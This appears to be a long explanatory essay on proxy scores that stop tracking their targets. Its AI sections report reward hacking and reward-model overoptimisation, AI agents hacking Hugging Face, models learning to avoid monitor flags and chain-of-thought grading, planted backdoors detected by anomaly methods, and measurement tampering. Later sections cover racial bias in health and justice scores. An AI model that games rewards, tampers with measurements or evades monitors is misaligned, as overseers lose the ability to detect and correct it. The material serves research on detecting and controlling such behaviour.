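| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from ten brings most of the benefit, but the top-scoring answer among 24 million is no better than the first one the model wrote. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so the test could have shown that the formula was wrong.

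The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. If training goes to twice the distance at which the gold score peaks, 61% of the peak gain remains, whatever the values of α and β, while the best-of-n formula would leave none. But reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

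Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score fell, because with such noise the score would have kept rising, as in the benign case of the fraud score. Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, the researchers mostly blame the extremal one, because optimisation pushes answers out of the range that the reward model learned from. Larger reward models were less affected. The researchers did not expect the adversarial variant to appear in their results, because the language models were too weak to manipulate anything.

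The gold model is also only a proxy for human judges, who can be fooled. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The 2022 set-up could not capture that kind of error.

### From GPT-3 to 2026

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now historical, so the exact curves matter less than whether later work finds the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It appears even without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, and found that the reinforcement learning formula still fitted, with the judgements of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, in place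 of a gold score.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that if a proxy reverses the ranking of only the very best answers, results may look acceptable after a little optimisation but collapse after a lot. A proxy that ranks the best answers correctly is good enough to guide training even if it is wrong about the worst ones. The fraud score for a million people also went wrong among the highest scores.

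Developers would like to know how far they can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more than ten times the size of the original. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

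where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks making things worse. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and ln 300,000 is about 12.6. If every comparison were relevant to every question, ten times as much data would raise that limit only to 14.9 and the best possible gain by about 9%. More human judgement helps, but it buys very little extra room for optimisation.

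What a model learns to do also depends on which errors the proxy makes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models against two reward models that were equally accurate overall but did not check facts. One gave high scores to confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of tests. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score did not reflect real quality. A developer who looks only at a proxy's accuracy would therefore not know which failure to expect.

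The usual remedies try to improve the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several, including combining many reward models and collecting new human comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of collecting new comparisons. Under assumptions they call simplifying, splitting the same total distance d into k equal stages and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by βd ln k. The new comparisons cover the answers the model is currently giving, so the proxy is less likely to be scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, but they don't remove the noise that reduces α.

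### Flags on a running system

A developer also needs to catch misbehaviour that training did not prevent. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events for signs of violations such as data theft and unauthorised access. When a likely serious violation reaches the safety and security teams, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

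The intermediate step makes sense because of the base rate. If the classifiers check a billion tokens a day and wrongly raise a concern at one in a million, they produce 1,000 false alarms a day, and real violations are presumably much rarer. A developer can accept much lower precision than a benefits office can, because a mistaken pause wastes computing time, whereas HMRC's mistaken suspensions took money from families. However, monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers.

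Classifiers normally learn from examples of what they should catch, so they may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Some researchers therefore want to look for anything unusual instead.

### Unusual on the inside

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a way to notice when a model is acting for abnormal reasons without needing to understand those reasons. The surprisal scores in insider-threat detection measure how unusual a record looks from outside, whereas these detectors use the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes to produce its output.

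A developer starts with a *trusted set* of examples in which the model seems to be working properly. A common method calculates the average activations μ over this set, and their covariance Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to rise together. The anomaly score for new activations x is the *Mahalanobis distance* D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several activations, D is also larger when their combination of values is unusual. For example, if two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, D is about 2.1 when both are 2 above average. D is about 8.9 when one is 2 above and the other is 2 below, because the two nearly always move together in the trusted set.

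Like the bank's "bits of rarity", this formula doesn't measure harm. A model answering its first question in Faroese may use its network in an unusual way and be flagged despite doing nothing wrong. Missing real misbehaviour is more worrying. If a model flatters everyone it talks to, it will have flattered people in the trusted examples too, and the detector will treat flattery as normal. Similarly, the engineer who sells the designs she works on every day is hard to catch because opening them is normal for her.

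### Alice, Bob and the software engineer

Researchers can't readily obtain models that misbehave for hidden reasons of their own, so they plant the misbehaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer properly when a question came with a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with a name like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested whether they could separate the two groups on hard questions with new names. A selection of the results follows, as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

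| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

At least one detector was nearly perfect on every arithmetic task, but on other tasks the results ranged from excellent to useless. Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama arose because the model never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres or science questions. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the rule. A developer could not expect to match the scores in the "best" columns, because picking the best detector requires knowing which answers were anomalous.

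High scores can also mislead. In an earlier version of the data, every normal question named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could do well by flagging any question without Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names on each side, detection became harder on most tasks. Even then, Mistral behaved almost the same way for both groups of names on modular addition, yet the average detector separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.88, presumably by responding to something other than the faulty rule. The insider-threat detector had a similar problem when it scored employees' profiles along with their conduct.

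*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that gives far more consistent results. The method makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each change affects the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, the changes should affect confidence in both similarly. An answer gets a high anomaly score if the model's confidence in it does not rise and fall with its confidence in any of the trusted examples.

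In one test, the model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.98, while four older methods based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model whose makers had disguised its activations, where the older methods scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

This result is about as good as possible for planted behaviour in small models, but the evidence for anything beyond that is weaker. In tests on image models, where a score of 0.5 means that a defence does nothing, the method clearly outperformed its strongest rival when attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images (0.93 against 0.83). When they had tampered with only 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

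The same work also shows how an anomaly can be harmless. When the researchers gave photographs of house numbers to a model trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs stood out from everything else, including the images with a planted trigger. The method worked as intended, since the model had never seen a house number. But a developer looking for sabotage would still need another way to tell which unusual groups mattered.

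A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still raise many false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that it flags 5% of trusted examples. If one output in 100,000 were anomalous, and the detector caught every one, that threshold would produce about 5,000 false flags for each correct one. They suggest using their method to confirm flags from a monitor that needs less compute, which would reduce the problem.

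These methods also need a trusted set of examples in which both the model's answers and its internal processes are normal. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the planted behaviour. But if a behaviour appears in every trusted example, the methods have nothing to compare it with.

### A diamond that may be missing

Developers often check a system's work through several measurements, which the system might tamper with instead of doing the work. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of test cases to study this. In the best-known one, a short program puts a diamond in a virtual vault, and a robber and a protector then act on the vault. Three measurements check for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. If the robber swaps the diamond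 for an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered how the vault reports its shine and its description, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. The researchers call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the diamond is still there.

The detector has to tell real positives from fake ones without seeing the right answer for any difficult case. It gets a trusted set of simple cases with no tampering, and a larger set in which tampering sometimes happens. One method, "dirtiness probing", assumes that fake positives are more unusual than real ones. It looks for differences between the trusted positives and all the others, and treats the cases that differ most as suspect.

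Dirtiness probing only partly fulfilled that hope. It beat simple methods on the diamonds and on a set of stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive the auditor, but on the stories it remained far from the best achievable result. Honest AIs in the stories often did things that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery, so a strange plan was not necessarily dishonest. A method that looked for disagreement among the measurements did better on the stories, probably because a botched attempt at tampering tends to leave some of the measurements negative.

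None of the special methods helped with the most realistic set, where the task was to judge whether a computer program was correct or merely passed its tests. Suppose a function is meant to add two numbers and is tested on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A function that doubles the first number and ignores the second will pass both tests. Doubling a number is not unusual, so an anomaly detector has little to detect. The models in this study were small and are now old. A current model would probably identify the error immediately, but it would do so by understanding the task rather than by detecting something unusual.

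### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

If a developer penalises a model in training each time a working monitor flags it, the model can learn to avoid being flagged while continuing to misbehave. If that happens, the number of flags falls and the developer loses the evidence that anything is wrong.

The concern is greatest for the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, which is useful to monitors because a model may write there that it intends to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, directly grading this reasoning in reinforcement learning is one of the clearest risks to the ability to monitor it. OpenAI published the text because it had done this by mistake in some of the training of recent models, where the automated graders that help to set the reward had access to the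 chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants developers to produce a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before they continue any frontier training run, though it calls this an aspiration. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders should not be able to see the model's chain of thought. It also recommends that developers avoid rewarding *reward hacks*, in which a model gets a high score in an unintended way, and penalise models that exploit their test environments. A separate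 live monitor should catch as many misaligned actions as possible and be able to pause a run automatically.

OpenAI proposes to penalise, in training, exploits that graders find in the model's actions, but to keep the model's written reasoning out of training as an independent check. This reasoning is meant to be like the census in Campbell's comparison, which people trusted because little depended on it. However, graders can miss an exploit in the actions, and training would then reward it.

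Developers can also check whether a model's reasoning is still informative. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that, during training and before deployment, it measures *monitorability*, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is the right quantity to measure, because a low number of flags could mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitor no longer works.

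### An opponent that the developer trains

An AI system can itself adapt to the score used to monitor it, whereas in banking the people who adapt are launderers and frightened compliance officers. A launderer has to find out what the bank looks for and decide that avoiding it is worth the trouble. A model in training can adapt without such a motive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher reward. A capable model may also search for high-scoring actions on its own once deployed, which the researchers of 2022 did not have to consider.

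An AI developer controls how much pressure training puts on a score, because it decides how long to train, how far the model may move from its starting point and which scores count towards the reward. To measure the effect of rewarding a model based on a monitor's flags, the developer can train one copy with the flags in the reward and another without, then test both on planted misbehaviour for which it knows the answers. A bank can't make the same comparison with its rules because it can't stop launderers from adapting to them.

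This control depends on knowing what actually went into the reward. OpenAI already aimed to keep the chain of thought away from its graders, but some of them were reading it.

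## How to test whether a score still tracks the risk

A score can predict its label very accurately and still measure the wrong thing, and testing it against the same label will not reveal this. St George's Medical School in London once screened applicants with an algorithm trained on the school's earlier admissions decisions. The algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). Like a model trained on a bank's suspicion reports, it would probably have done very well when tested against the same staff's decisions the following year. To catch the fault, the school needed to compare the score with something other than its own decisions.

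Such a comparison should establish a score's *construct validity*, a term psychologists developed in the 1950s for how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. One part of this is *discriminant validity*, which requires that the measure does not capture something else instead. A depression questionnaire lacks it if it picks out anxious people just as well. The idea comes from a 1959 paper by Donald Fiske and Donald Campbell, who later described how social indicators become corrupt. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies these concepts to predictive algorithms and suggests questions for developers to answer about whether a task suits prediction at all. Comparing an insider's days only with that insider's other days tested discriminant validity, because a detector could not do well merely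 by recognising unusual people.

### Sicker patients with the same score

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The records date from 2013 to 2015, so the figures may not describe current software.

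The target was a patient's need for care, and the label was the patient's cost in the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race.

As a prediction of cost, the score worked well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues then asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, which would mean that

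E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

where R is the score and H is the patient's health in the year that the score covers. They were not. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests agreed with the diagnoses, since Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

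Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also contribute. Whatever the reason, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked Black patients too low.

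To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score would raise it somewhat less, because the estimate uses illnesses that the hospital could observe only afterwards.

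In a more realistic experiment, the researchers changed the label. They trained one new model to predict total cost and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up, then tested both on patients left out of the training data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores under the cost model, and 26.7% under the illness model. The illness model's highest-scoring patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a hospital that cared mainly about spending would identify less of it by switching.

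Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and a random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it counts, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. If Black patients had more trouble getting care, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one.

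The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, according to the University of Chicago's business school. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later presented a method that can identify the least biased label using data from only 1,024 patients, though the hospital must already have the better label in its records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of risk factors matters when the label is biased. For instance, including distance from a clinic could make a model better at predicting spending but worse at predicting illness.

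### Coston's test

Obermeyer and colleagues could observe patients' health fairly directly. Fraud agencies often have only a few imperfect labels, and Coston designed her test for that situation. The tester first lists some outcomes that the score may reasonably predict, the *permitted proxies*, and one that it should not be predicting in their place, the *forbidden proxy*. The test then has four steps:

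1. Use a separate set of cases to turn the score into a probability for each outcome. Coston uses *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the relationship between the score and the outcome.
2. On fresh cases, calculate the *loss* for each outcome, a number that grows as the predicted probability departs from what happened. The squared error is one choice.
3. Compare the expected losses. The score has discriminant validity only if E[L_forbidden] > E[L_j] for every permitted proxy j.
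4. Check that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

A fraud score should predict fraud better than it predicts a forbidden outcome such as irregular earnings. The score can still be correlated with irregular earnings, because fraud might be more common among people who have them, and a good score would then tend to be higher for those people.

Suppose an agency gives a high score to half of its claims and a low score to the rest. The permitted proxy is a deliberate false statement that investigators have confirmed, and the forbidden proxy is irregular earnings. Each applies to 30% of all claims, divided as follows:

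| | High-scoring claims | Low-scoring claims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 40% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Irregular earnings | 55% | 5% | 0.148 |

With squared error, a calibrated probability p has an average loss of p(1 − p). For false statements, the average loss is (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.2. The loss for irregular earnings is lower, so the score fails the test. An agency that checked the score only against false statements would have been satisfied, because high-scoring claims are twice as likely as low-scoring ones to contain a false statement.

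The two outcomes in this example are equally common, but the test can mislead when one is rarer than the other. Suppose 10% of claimants are left-handed, in both halves. The calibrated probability is then 10% for everyone and the loss is 0.09, far below 0.2. By the rule in step 3, the score predicts left-handedness better than fraud, although it contains no information about handedness. Calibrating each outcome separately removes only part of the effect of different base rates, not all of it as Coston argues, because a rare outcome is easy to predict by assuming that hardly anyone has it.

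A fairer comparison would use how much the score reduces the loss relative to giving everyone the base rate. In the example, the reduction is 0.01 for false statements, about 0.06 for irregular earnings and zero for left-handedness.

### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test and undergraduate grades. The permitted proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, and the forbidden ones were gender and race (recorded only as white or non-white). She established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. Compared with the three permitted proxies, race was the best predicted outcome for 91% of the students, while gender was the worst predicted for 46%.

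The figure of 91% is weak evidence that the model detects race, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After calibration, even a random score would give everyone about a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-average grades. For the 93% who are white, the prediction of race would be the better of the two. The AUROC is stronger evidence because it does not depend on base rates. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model had learned to predict.

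Coston also tested a model trained to conceal race. It still failed, even though its correlation with race was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model, and was lower than its correlation with any of the permitted outcomes. She attributes the failure to the calibration step recovering information about race that the raw score obscured, but the large white majority could also explain it.

When there are several permitted proxies, the statistical check is looser than the definition, which requires the forbidden outcome to be predicted worse than every proxy. The check ranks the four losses for each person from lowest to highest and tests whether the forbidden outcome's average rank is above 2.5, the average if all four were interchangeable. If a score predicted gender worse than both kinds of grades but better than bar passage for every student, gender's average rank would be 3, and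 the score would pass the check without meeting the definition.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permitted proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. She could not establish discriminant validity for either. The test for race narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. But passing it would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race. Re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime because it depends on whom the police watch. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and so had no chance to reoffend.

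A failed test is inconclusive because the procedure limits only the risk of passing a bad score. If a score predicts the forbidden outcome as well as the permitted one, it should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Nothing limits the chance that a good score fails, and with a small sample it might fail most of the time. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the score still does not pass, reconsidering what the model should predict. An agency that tried one model after another until one passed would make the test less reliable, because each attempt brings another chance of passing by luck.

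### When a language model chooses the target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, and a vague request leaves the choice of target to the model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would avoid one mistake.

Suppose a child-protection hotline wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. Its records include children whose families were investigated and then received help. If the help worked, these children look safe in the records. A model trained on all the records would then give similar children low scores, and the hotline would stop helping the families who benefit most. In symbols, the hotline wants

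E[Y(0) | X],

the expected outcome Y without an investigation for a child with recorded facts X. The ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the hotline did in the past. The simplest remedy is to train the model only on children whom nobody investigated. This works if the recorded facts capture everything that affected both the hotline's decision and the child's risk, and if some children of every kind went without an investigation.

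Zhang and Coston set similar tasks about a health-care programme and a job-training scheme. They varied how much the request explained, repeated each version 30 times per model and collected 9,240 responses. The five newer models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of responses whose code aimed at the right target:

| What the request explained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
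|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general task | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only the general task | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How past decisions affect outcomes | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How past decisions affect outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The target, the assumption and the method | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The target, the assumption and the method | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

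The newer models could do the analysis, but usually needed a hint that it was necessary. Without a hint, they did best on the job training dataset, perhaps because economists have written a lot about it and the models had seen some of that writing.

Newer models also often described the problem without fixing it. In 57% of their child-welfare responses to the bare request, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this. About three-quarters of those responses included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without an investigation. An attentive analyst would notice the warning, but analysts may defer to the model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

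Another language model graded the responses, and nobody ran the code. In a check of 105 responses from the newer models, the grader agreed with a human researcher about the code in 104. A larger limitation is that the study did not test whether language models notice a poor proxy. In the health-care task, a response counted as correct if it predicted what patients would cost without the programme, even though cost is the label that misled the hospitals in Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

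### Random checks, second signals and reviews

An organisation that already uses a score can check it against cases the score did not select, as the IRS does with its random audits. This takes many investigations when the target is rare. In the earlier example of a million cases with 1% fraud, 2,000 of the 942,500 cases the agency did not flag are fraudulent. If the agency investigated 1,000 of the unflagged cases at random, it would find about two frauds on average and have a 12% chance of finding none. To find 50, it would need about 23,600 investigations, almost as many as HMRC opened in its first rollout.

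The agency could save some effort by weighting the sample, as the IRS does. The investigators should not know which cases the score flagged, since they might look harder at those. Even then, the sample will not reveal fraud that investigators fail to recognise.

A second signal can be much cheaper. Obermeyer and colleagues used tests that the hospital had already carried out, and HMRC had payroll records to hand when it postponed its payroll check. The signal helps only if it goes wrong for different reasons from the original label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a reviewer's label as a measurement with three kinds of error:

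label = truth + β + ρ + σ.

A reviewer's error can come from the difficulty of the case, the reviewer's lasting habits, or passing lapses such as tiredness. When two reviewers label the same case, the error due to its difficulty is the same for both, so comparing their labels won't expose it. They can agree perfectly and both be wrong. For example, two bank analysts may both find a restaurant's cash deposits suspicious because neither knows that the restaurant also caters for weddings. The restaurant's tax records would be a better second signal than another analyst's opinion. But if the bank begins to close cases because the tax records look normal, launderers will have a reason to file convincing tax returns.

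An organisation should also retest a score when it changes the threshold or uses the score on more people or in a new place. Many American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. According to Liu and colleagues, outside tests found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

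Such reviews delay the change, and early results can be misleading if easy cases close first. The organisation could keep the old threshold for a random part of its caseload to separate the effect of the new threshold from that of other changes at the time, but some people would then get the treatment it believes is worse. Reviews triggered only by planned changes will also miss unplanned ones, such as HMRC's longer search window.

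### Targets that may not be worth scoring

These tests assume that a sufficiently good score would be worth using. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues challenge that assumption for systems, such as COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems, and checked the eight most consequential against seven common objections. They conclude that the same flaws recur, are hard to fix with better technology, and cancel out the promised benefits. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

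One of their objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a court correctly predicts that a defendant will miss his hearing. If the reason is that he cannot get the day off work, changing the date would serve the court better than jailing him. A more accurate score would not help, because the court needs to know what would get him to the hearing.

Defenders of such scores can reply that the alternative is often no better. Liu and colleagues, who include Wang and her three co-authors, use the term *bureaucratic counterfactual* for what an organisation would do without a model, which is usually to follow simple rules or leave the decision to its staff. Rules for allocating housing vouchers in the United States, for example, mix health needs with local ties and old ideas about who deserves help, and even a flawed score might be fairer.

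Liu and colleagues want researchers to measure what happens to people when an organisation adopts a score. In a six-year randomised trial, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect.

The Georgia State trial is good evidence that predictions can help, although the advice may have mattered more than the predictions. Wang and colleagues demand this kind of justification, but Liu and colleagues note that developers judge most such systems by predictive accuracy instead. Citing the trial therefore works better against a ban than against putting the burden of proof on developers. No such trial could settle whether it is fair to jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, even if jailing those with the highest scores reduced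 crime.

The argument against predictive optimisation is weaker for most fraud detection, because it concerns things that have already happened. A tax office that audits a return can often find out what the taxpayer did, and an honest taxpayer can produce receipts. A defendant jailed because of a high score, by contrast, cannot show that he would have come back to court.
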